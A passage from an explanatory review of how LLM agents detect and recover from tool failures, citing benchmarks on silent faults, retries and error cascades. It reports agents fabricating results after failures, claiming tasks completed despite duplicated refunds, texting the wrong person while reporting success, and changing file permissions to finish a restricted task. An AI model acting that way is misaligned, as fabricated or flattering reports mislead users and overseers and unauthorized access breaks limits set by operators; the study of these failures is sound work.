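Replacing the mock with a real test account removes some of these problems, but the account will usually still be small. Suppose it holds three orders, all from the same invented customer. If the order service ignores the customer filter, the agent still gets the right three orders. They also fit on one page, so the test can't reveal that the live service cuts its results off at 100. Li, Guo and colleagues had this problem in their measurements. Nine filters seemed to have no effect, but the researchers could be sure of only two, both on searches with more than 246 million results. The other seven searches returned between 2 and 50 results, too few to tell whether the filters worked.

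Test accounts also carry little traffic. Pandey and Singh found a fault in their own test system that appeared only under load. The system stored all conversation histories in a shared cache. It preserved them almost perfectly with 5 conversations at once, but with 100 its preservation score fell to about 28% because the conversations were overwriting one another's histories. Every request still returned a success code. A developer who tests the refund agent with one customer at a time would never trigger a fault like this.

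Credentials are usually new when a test runs. If a developer creates a 30-day access token in the morning and the tests finish by lunch, the token will first expire in production. Moving an application to a live server can also break a valid credential. When Weber and colleagues deployed theirs, the container software altered the dollar signs in a stored password hash, and the server rejected the login until they doubled each one.

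### Why silent failures go unreported

Developers could add these conditions to their tests if they knew which failures occur in production. Pandey and Singh argue that the public record of failures is biased towards visible ones. When a tool returns an error code, an alert goes off and an engineer investigates and files a bug report. A wrong answer with a success code triggers no alert, so it may never reach a bug tracker. They compare this to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain in view.

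Their catalogue of failures in gateways, the software that routes requests to several model providers, lists three visible failures and two silent ones, both discovered indirectly. They noticed the overwritten histories only because they were already measuring whether conversations stayed coherent. In the other case, a gateway gave every tool call in a response the same index number, so the receiving program joined the arguments of separate calls into one invalid string. The error appeared a turn later, and developers spent a long time looking for a network fault.

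Pandey and Singh also conclude that silent failures are the most severe, but two examples cannot establish that. The bias they describe is still plausible, and it makes bug reports a poor way to estimate how common silent failures are. Dip and colleagues avoided this problem by probing services directly, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure.

### The precedent from ordinary software

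Visible failures can also do great damage, even when the programmers expected them. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines, including Cassandra and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had signalled a non-fatal error, and the error-handling code made things worse. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling.

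| Fault behind the catastrophic failure | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The code contained a note to finish it later | 2% |
| The handling was so wrong that running it once would have exposed the fault | 23% |
| More complex faults in error handling | 34% |
| Causes other than bad error handling | 8% |

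The first four rows make up the 58% that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed, according to Yuan and colleagues. One unfinished handler, which contained little more than the comment "TODO", left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues also found that a unit test, which tests one small part of a program, could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures, and that 98% needed no more than three machines. The developers had tested these systems heavily, including with random faults. Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to a test that runs it.

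The sample includes only errors that led to a reported failure, so the 92% is not the share of badly handled errors that end in catastrophe. The sample also comes from bug trackers, so it probably under-represents silent failures. Incorrect results accounted for 44 of the 198 failures but only one of the 48 catastrophic ones.

A refund agent handles errors in two places. Ordinary code in the harness catches a timeout, decides whether to retry and attaches the idempotency key. A developer can test each branch of this code, as Yuan and colleagues recommend. The language model handles any errors the harness passes on. Passing a test once is much weaker evidence for the model than for the code, because the model's response to the same timeout can vary from run to run.

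## What agents do when a tool fails

If the refund agent's order lookup fails, the agent has to detect the failure, choose a different action, complete the refund another way if possible, and tell the customer truthfully what happened. A test that scores only completed tasks can't distinguish these four stages, so it gives a zero both to an agent that reports that the payment service is down and to one that invents a confirmation number. The stages also need different remedies, because a list of backup tools doesn't help an agent that hasn't detected the failure.

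### Noticing the failure

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured several of these stages separately. The experiment consisted of 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as those for booking travel and trading shares. Kraishan compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, with standard models from the same family. There were three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

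In most trials, software between the agent and its tools caused one fault and then let later calls work normally. Three of the four types of fault were visible: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the service reject the call. In the fourth, silent type, the call succeeded but returned altered data, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model that was not told which trials had a fault then read the tool result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

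| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 91.2% |
| Renamed-parameter error | 91.2% |
| Altered data, no error | 58.8% |
| Correct data | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three visible faults equally often, 91.3% of the time overall, even though the faults call for different responses. They noticed the silent fault 32 percentage points less often.

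The last row matters because some of the 58.8% must be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. Suppose agents raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not the data are wrong. If n is the share of silent faults they notice because of the fault itself, then

0.588 = n + (1 − n) × 0.268, so n = 0.44.

The same calculation gives 0.88 for visible failures. By this estimate, the agents noticed fewer than half of the silent faults. The estimate relies on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a wrong balance but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The judging model also made some mistakes, although its judgments matched a human coder's on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

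Telling the two Claude models to check their results did not improve their detection of silent faults. Kraishan added a line to their prompts asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of silent faults without the line and 59.6% with it.

A longer warning worked much better on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 simulated tasks built by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026). *When Tools Fail* reports results for each task with visible and silent faults, some of which cleared after one call while others persisted. The warning told the agent that tools might fail, to check for missing fields and unreasonable values, and to stop and explain if no tool could do the job. The table gives success rates for two of the nine models. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 77% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71%.

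| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, passes | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, persists | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, passes | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, persists | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

The two experiments probably disagree because their silent faults differ. ToolMaze's include physically impossible values, self-contradictory records and replies on the wrong subject, which an agent can recognise once it looks for them, whereas a share price that is 20% too high may look normal. ToolMaze's warning also includes instructions on what to do next. On the quarter of tasks with no alternative route, stopping counts as success when the fault persists, so part of the gain on persistent faults may come from the warning's permission to stop, but this can't explain the gains on temporary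 faults.

Even with the warning, silent faults remained much harder to recover from. Across the nine models, agents recovered from about 81% of temporary visible faults and 28% of silent ones. The absolute scores may be somewhat too low because, as Dip and colleagues found, when a model requested several calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history. The model then continued as if the other calls had run.

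### Finding another way to finish the task

After noticing a failure, an agent still has to find an alternative. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested this with 830 questions and 4,450 functions for looking up the answers. At least two separate routes led to each answer. When an agent tried one route, the software disabled that route and returned an instruction to try a different function. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 71.4% to 41.1%.

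The error message was explicit, so these agents almost certainly noticed the failure. Their main difficulty was searching. In more than half of each model's failures, the agent's searches never returned the right function. When Wang and colleagues put only the three relevant functions in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy after a fault. The models are old, but the distinction between noticing a failure and finding an alternative is still useful. A refund agent with four tools has few alternatives to search through, while one connected to hundreds of company services could fail to find the right one even with perfect error messages.

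Agents also differ in when they give up. When only irrelevant functions were available, Llama 3.3 was more likely to give up, while Qwen 2.5 often continued until it ran out of turns.

Kraishan's results on recovery also suggest that losing a tool is worse than a passing fault. A trial counted as recovered if the simulated systems ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates should be compared with 63.3% rather than 100%. Agents recovered in 59.6% of trials after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after altered data, all within the ordinary variation between runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

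The result for altered data can overstate how well agents recover. If the refund agent reads the wrong delivery date and passes it on to the customer, the measure still counts a full recovery because the database is unchanged.

Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. This advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model the agent used. Across all faults, agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6%) or missed it (55.7%), but that comparison is misleading because altered data was both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least damaging to the final state.

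Listing alternative tools can help an agent after it notices a fault. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used fault-free runs to learn rules about normal results, for example that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, their software attached a notice that described the violation and listed other tools, but left the choice to the agent. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models whose prompts already warned about faulty tools.

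Most of the gain came from the list of tools. In separate tests, a notice without the list brought no measurable gain, and the gain returned when the list was restored. More detail about the fault made no detectable difference. This fits Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where agents knew that a function had failed but not what to do next. But the software has to detect a fault first, and among faults modelled on published production incidents, it detected only 46% of those its learned rules didn't cover. The notices also had no measurable net effect on tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps.

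### Changing how the error reaches the model

When a tool fails, the harness normally puts the error where the tool's result would go. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether a model responds differently when the same information appears elsewhere in the conversation. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, change it after a fixable one, or stop and tell the user when nothing could help.

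The researchers wrote a note that described the failed call, repeated its error and gave one sentence of advice. In one arrangement, they deleted the failed call from the history and usually added the note to the user's original message. In another, they kept the failed call and added the note after it as a new user message. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly after 95% of unrecoverable errors when it received the ordinary tool result. With an identically worded note, it stopped after 2% when the failed call was deleted and 100% when the note followed the failed call.

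Much of the average difference between those two arrangements came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without those models, the arrangements differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new message. The best arrangement for one model may therefore not suit another.

Woo and colleagues then built the new-message arrangement into the software that runs the model, with rules for recognising errors automatically. This raised success on ToolMaze's visible faults by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. These gains reflect both the advice and its placement. The rules supplied the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, and a version that was always given the correct fault type raised success by a further 17 to 19 points.

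On Kraishan's 24 tasks, by contrast, the new software had no measurable effect (the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points). Timeouts and renamed parameters had barely affected the final state in the original experiment, so there may have been little to improve. Missing tools had affected the final state, but the software classed those errors as ambiguous and attached no advice. It also responds only to explicit errors, so it can't help with altered data.

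After a temporary error, the note's advice that retrying the same call should succeed would be dangerous for a refund agent, because a payment that times out may already have gone through. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting this advice to calls that only read data or are safe to repeat, but their software doesn't check which calls those are.

The note also made reports more honest in a small test with a coding agent. A data service refused access, so the agent could not complete its task. With the note, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B reported the refusal in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the rest of the runs, they wrote a results file whose contents they must have invented.

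### Honest failures and fabricated answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied such inventions on a larger scale in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their test system, RetryRealistic, gives agents eight tools that work with real files, databases, a local web server and a shell. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and a second way to reach it, and ran them with nine kinds of fault. A grader compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

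| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same share of correct answers, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A test that recorded only correct answers would rate them about equally, even though Haiku would give customers many more false statements.

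The results varied even more between faults:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
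| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Every model fabricated most often when a tool returned partial results. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. When the system denied permission, agents almost never found the answer, but they usually admitted that they hadn't.

Kaynar and colleagues found that the kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, while the model explained 3.8%. They conclude that the kind of fault matters more, but both shares are small. They tested only four models, so adding a much stronger or weaker one could change the comparison.

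The individual percentages are also less trustworthy than the differences between faults, because the same models and grading rules produced all the figures. An ordinary arithmetic slip counts as fabrication, and the paper gives no rate of wrong answers for its fault-free runs, so some of the 17.3% average may have nothing to do with faults. The 38.3% for partial results probably understates the effect of truncated data, because 84 of the 307 partial-result faults that occurred didn't change the data. An agent that runs out of steps without answering counts as an honest failure.

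The success rate after denied permission is low partly because the test system stopped agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count changing the permissions to complete the task as recovery, but a company that had restricted the file on purpose would call it a security breach and would probably prefer that the agent report that it failed.

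### Silent ingestion

In one run, a truncated read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging a problem, and uses it in its answer. They contrast this with another plausible explanation, that agents keep retrying a broken tool, run short of steps and make something up.

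The retry counts appear to support silent ingestion, and they are evidence against the idea that repeated failure drives agents to invent answers. On persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried three or more times. This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A truncated result doesn't produce a visible failure, so runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group almost automatically. When the system denied permission or required a login, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

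A more direct count includes only partial and malformed results. In 554 of the 609 runs with such a fault, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating the call would have returned damaged data again, so to get the right answer the agent needed to check the result against another source, such as a row count.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the tasks, models and timing of the fault the same and changed only what the faulty tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. The partial data must therefore have caused most of the difference. The effect was large for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and 0% with the message, but small for Llama 3.1 8B, at 37% and 33%.

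Writing out their reasoning before acting seems to help agents notice tool failures. When Kaynar and colleagues made agents act without reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% when tools returned partial results. The share of correct answers did not change.

This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their standard counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered equally often. One possible explanation is that reasoning models recognise some faults in their private thinking and act on them without mentioning them, which counts as not noticing. Kraishan also compared models that had different training, while the other experiment removed the reasoning steps from the same models.

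To reduce fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor with two parts. The first was a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviewed each step after an error appeared and could send the agent a correction. The second checked the final answer before it went out. Ordinary code checked whether the answer's values appeared in any tool output and recomputed sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. A language model then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

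With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Both parts ran together, so the improvement can't all be credited to the answer checks. Using code for most of the checking was still sensible, because an early version that just asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 total would pass the code checks because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. A prompt that told agents to report missing data and never invent values reduced overall fabrication to 13.7%, but on partial results the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction can't help when the agent has no sign that its data are incomplete.

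In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) got a much larger improvement from a short instruction, on an easier problem. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up single values, such as an account balance, with tools that always returned something unusable. When the tool reported an error, the model never fabricated a value or invented a reason for refusing. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", the model did one or the other 45.3% of the time. That figure overstates the danger because it counts repeating the unusable text as fabrication, and few customers would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a balance.

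They then required the model to begin its answer by stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. The rate of dishonest answers across all kinds of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the prompt told the model to verify the result but gave it no explicit option to report failure, the rate was 6.5%. The model probably answered dishonestly because the original prompt told it to answer from the tool's value and gave it no alternative. Such prompts are common. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined specified what to do after a tool failed.

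But every tool result in that experiment was unusable, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. A developer would also need to test the extra line on usable results. The line may also do little for truncated tables, because half a sales table still contains numbers the model can add up. When Sethi and colleagues cut off a response, they removed the requested value, and the model answered dishonestly only 3.5% of the time even without the extra line.

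### Newer models and business data

Many of the models in these experiments are small or mid-range, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the leading models. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests both, along with eight open-weight models including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on nine workflows from real e-commerce systems. In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, but a faulty profile tool reports the user's main interest as "blockchain" because one video mentioned it.

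In most experiments, agents take different steps before reaching a fault, or never reach it. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every model the same recorded history up to a chosen tool result, then let it continue freely. They made three versions of each of 167 cases, in which the tool returned the correct value, an explicit error or a plausible wrong value.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range for all ten models |
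|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6–82.7% |
| Success after an explicit error | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Success after a wrong value | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–40.3% |
| Noticed the wrong value | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8–33.6% |

Silent errors did more harm than explicit ones for every model, not just the small ones. On matched cases, the gap was 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.5 for GPT-5.5, and 21 to 27 for the rest. Opus 4.8 handled wrong values best, but its gap was narrow partly because it also tied for the lowest success rate after explicit errors. These results give reason to expect that silent errors will remain a problem in the current leading models, but they aren't enough to predict the rates.

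Agents noticed errors much less often than the 58.8% in Kraishan's experiment, partly because the definition of noticing is stricter and requires an agent to both identify the anomaly and act on it. The wrong values were also less obviously wrong. When the value was a category at the wrong level of detail, for instance, agents noticed about 10% of the time and succeeded in 14% of runs.

In this test, calling the original tool again would have returned the correct value. Agents that noticed a problem and called the tool again succeeded in 65.5% of runs, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed a problem but didn't call it again. Some agents failed even with good evidence. One recovered the right timestamps and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the period it was examining and chose the wrong comment.

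Noticing the error doesn't explain all of the successes, though. On average, the models noticed a wrong value in about 24% of runs and succeeded in about 33%. Even if 65.5% of the runs with noticing had succeeded, those successes would make up only about 16% of all runs. In the other successful runs, either the agent reached the right answer without mentioning the error, or the language model that graded the answers marked a wrong answer as correct.

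Zhang and colleagues also told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and consider whether it needed checking. All three noticed more errors and retried the original tool more often. Their success rates rose only modestly, and Opus 4.8's did not rise.

A tool result can also mislead an agent even when everything in it is accurate. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on the kinds of tools a voice assistant uses. When search results included sponsored entries or other irrelevant data, the share of correct tool calls fell from 59.8% to 47.0%. This is a relative drop of 21%, though the paper reports 27.3% because it divides the loss by the lower figure. In one conversation, an agent correctly listed recipes that took under 20 minutes. When the user asked for the fifth and seventh, it fetched two sponsored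 recipes that weren't on its list.

The same paper describes agents that noticed an explicit error and responded badly. In one case, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had sent a message. When the agent tried to retrieve ten messages, the tool returned an error indicating that only recent ones were available. The agent could have asked for fewer, but instead it opened the contact list, texted John Hill, the first name on it, and reported that the message had arrived. The report named the recipient, so the user could discover the mistake, but only after the wrong person had received the text.

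## How one tool error spreads through a run

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, but a faulty search gives the refund agent somebody else's order for a $90 blender. The agent applies the policy to the blender, refunds $90 and tells the customer that the money for the kettle is on its way. It would probably have avoided all three mistakes if the search had returned the right order. This is a cascade, in which one error causes further errors in later steps or connected systems. Misspelling the customer's name would be an independent error, because a correct search result would not have prevented it.

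### Telling a cascade from separate errors

To find out whether an early error caused the later ones, a developer can correct it, rerun the agent from that point and check whether the later errors disappear. *EDGE* (2026) does this by patching one error at a time and labeling the effect on later errors. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) instead plants false evidence at one step of a search agent's run and tests whether the agent recovers or carries the evidence forward. Both methods require rerunning the agent, because editing a finished transcript can't show how the agent would have responded to the change.

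A single rerun is weak evidence, since runs vary even when nothing is changed. Suppose the refund agent misquotes the policy in 15 of 20 reruns with the wrong order and in 2 of 20 with the right one. The wrong order then explains most of the misquotes, but not all. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that changing individual steps and rerunning the rest turned a substantial fraction of failed runs into successes. Some failed runs would also succeed if repeated unchanged, so a repair is evidence that a particular step caused the failure only if it works more often than a plain rerun.

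Reading the transcript is quicker but less reliable. According to *FALAT* (2026), language models looking for the decisive error often pick a later step that only passed it on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

### The compounding arithmetic

People often explain agent failures by multiplying success rates. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting five steps right is 0.95^5, or 77%. For 20 steps it is 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chance of success s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

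H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with a 95% success rate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing about 69, so a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible.

Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. The calculation also assumes that every step matters to the outcome. None of these assumptions is quite true of the refund agent. It may notice that it has the wrong order and search again, or look up a product description that doesn't affect the refund.

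The success rate rises if the agent corrects some of its errors or if some steps don't affect the result. It can rise or fall if errors in different steps are related, even if the agent gets 95% of steps right on average. An expired password might make every call fail in one run and none in the next. In the extreme case, 5% of runs contain all the errors and the other 95% are perfect. Errors could also be more spread out, for example if one mistake made the agent more careful for the rest of the run. If no run had more than one error, a 5% error rate per step would make 25% of five-step runs fail.

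| Assumption, with 95% of steps right on average | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no correction | 77% | 36% |
| Independent steps, 60% of errors corrected in time | 90% | 67% |
| Independent steps, two in five irrelevant | 86% | 54% |
| Errors concentrated in as few runs as possible | 95% | 95% |
| Errors spread over as many runs as possible | 75% | 0% |

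How much an agent corrects depends on whether it can see the error. At the recovery rates from ToolMaze, about 81% for temporary visible faults and 28% for silent ones, the refund agent's success over five steps would be about 95% if its errors were visible and 83% if they were silent. (This is only a rough guide, because ToolMaze measures recovery over whole tasks.)

How the developer measured the 95% also matters. If it is the success rate when every earlier step was right, 77% is the correct chance of a run with no errors, even if one error makes later ones more likely. That effect is limited to runs that already contain an error, where it can make recovery less likely and increase the damage.

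### Random tool failures on longer tasks

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how unreliable tools affect tasks of different lengths. In its course-scheduling tasks, the agent must fill between 1 and 21 empty places in a 35-place timetable. It has 25 candidate courses for each empty place and must stay within limits such as those on total credits and cost. Some candidates are decoys that fit their own place but break a limit on the whole timetable.

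Yang and colleagues randomly rejected 10% of the agent's tool calls, then 30%. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, did noticeably worse at 10% and worse again at 30%. The rejections especially hurt performance on tasks with more empty places and more decoys. Longer tasks have more failures because they require more calls. At a 10% rejection rate, a task with five calls has a 41% chance of at least one rejection, and a task with 20 calls has an 88% chance.

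The experiment is also evidence against the simplest version of the compounding argument, in which a single rejected call ruins a run. With working tools, this model averaged 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark. If that version were right, a task with 156 calls would have succeeded about once in 14 million attempts at the 10% rejection rate, and performance could hardly have fallen further at 30%. The agent must have recovered from most rejections.

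Extra calls probably don't explain the whole decline either. At a 30% rejection rate, repeating every rejected call until it worked would raise 156 calls to about 223, and the limit was 600 steps. The hardest tasks may have reached that limit, but in others the agent probably continued without information it needed. The results are weak evidence about any particular combination of length and difficulty, because each of the 54 combinations had only one task. They also come from one model and one kind of task.

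### A wrong value in later calls

Once the refund agent has the wrong order number, it may put that number into the policy check, the refund and the confirmation message. Every service accepts it because the order exists. A number that matched no order would probably do less harm, because the next service would report an error.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how agents fill in the parameters of their calls. They sorted the errors into five kinds:

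- a missing parameter
- an unrequested extra parameter, such as a limit on the number of results
- an invented parameter name
- a value in the wrong type or format
- a value that doesn't match the task, such as the wrong country.

An invented name stops the call, while a wrong country can pass unnoticed.

They then took 600 correct runs for each of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Plus, and made 15 kinds of change to the user's request, the tools' documentation or the tools' results. When they removed one detail from the request, 42% to 59% of runs contained a value that didn't match the task, often because the model made one up. Some agents instead used another tool to look up the missing detail. When the documentation gave the wrong data types, 20% to 24% of runs had values in the wrong type or format. No other change pushed that rate above 7.3%.

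Changes to tool results appeared to do less harm. Depending on the model and the change, 1% to 20% of runs then contained a value that didn't match the task. Those rates may overstate the effect. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 18% to 22% after nearly every mild change, including reordering the documentation, so much of it may be ordinary variation between runs. Xiong and colleagues mostly changed the format of the results, for example by renaming fields, and did not substitute a plausible wrong value. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how far a wrong order number would spread through a run.

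More than half of the failed runs contained more than one kind of error, which Xiong and colleagues interpret as errors causing one another. They also report that most kinds of error tended to lead to values that didn't match the task. Neither result establishes that one error caused another. Removing a detail from the request could cause two errors in the same call without one leading to the other. A common error will also accompany most rare ones by coincidence. If 80% of failed runs had a mismatched value and 10% had an extra parameter, and the two were unrelated, 80% of the runs with an extra parameter would also have a mismatched value, but only 10% of the runs with a mismatched value would have an extra parameter. To establish the cause, someone would have to correct one error and rerun the agent.

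### Repeated calls that use up the budget

Most harnesses limit the number of calls in a run. Suppose the refund agent needs five calls and is allowed 20. If the order lookup is down for a minute and the agent tries it 16 times, only four calls remain. The run will then fail even if the lookup works on the next attempt, and the customer won't get the refund.

Woo and colleagues found that when a data service refused access in the coding tasks, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests to it and Qwen3-32B made 3.8, although repeating the request could not help. With the added note about the failure, both made a single request. In a separate test with temporary errors, where retrying was the right response, five of six models retried in at most 37% of cases. These models often fail to match their response to the kind of error.

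*SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tools, found that weaker models often got stuck repeating similar tool calls. Across 6,617 errors, models responded to a median of 32.9% of the error signals and fixed faulty parameters 6.6% of the time. Stronger models recovered more often, but inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4's recovery rate was 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12.

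Repeated errors can also end a run too early. *PruneTIR* (2026) describes two cases in which Qwen3-8B used a code tool to solve mathematics problems. In one, it repeated a faulty call until it reached the turn limit. In the other, after a series of errors, it stopped checking its work and answered 16 when the correct answer was 385.

### Retries that repeat the action

The customer who received $80 instead of $40 for a cracked kettle had paid $120 for the whole order. The payment record now shows an $80 refund, so the payment service will refund only $40 more. If the customer returns the other item, which cost $80, a few weeks later, the service will reject the refund. The separate run handling that return will fail even though its own tools are working correctly.

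The agent that caused the problem probably won't report it. In Li's experiments, agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicated action. The newest models handle the simplest case well, where a request has gone through but the reply is lost. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these runs because they checked before retrying. But they duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way.

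Agents can duplicate actions more often when they have a way to check whether the first attempt worked. When a request took effect despite an error, these models duplicated 28% of the unprotected actions they could look up in an up-to-date list. The rate was only 13% for actions they could not look up, because they usually asked a person instead.

The model may also be unaware of some retries, because many client libraries, which handle the connection to a service, repeat failed requests automatically. When Li added up to three automatic retries that the model could not see, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A developer reading the agent's transcript would see one refund request and might not realize that the software had sent it more than once.

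### Errors that stay in the context

An earlier error can also make later ones more likely, even if it doesn't pass on a wrong value. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple task. The model gets a list of many common words, each with a number. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

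To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. A wrong running total doesn't explain this, because they counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after 100 turns with a clean history but still got worse with a faulty one. The researchers suggest that the model continues the pattern it sees, including the mistakes.

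Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging because many current agents run on models that think before acting. But in that task the models could largely ignore their earlier answers, and their reasoning never referred back to them. A refund agent has to use earlier results, since one of them contains the order number.

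Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that the pattern resembles about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are loose because the researchers counted failures in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may do that for other reasons, such as having no better option.

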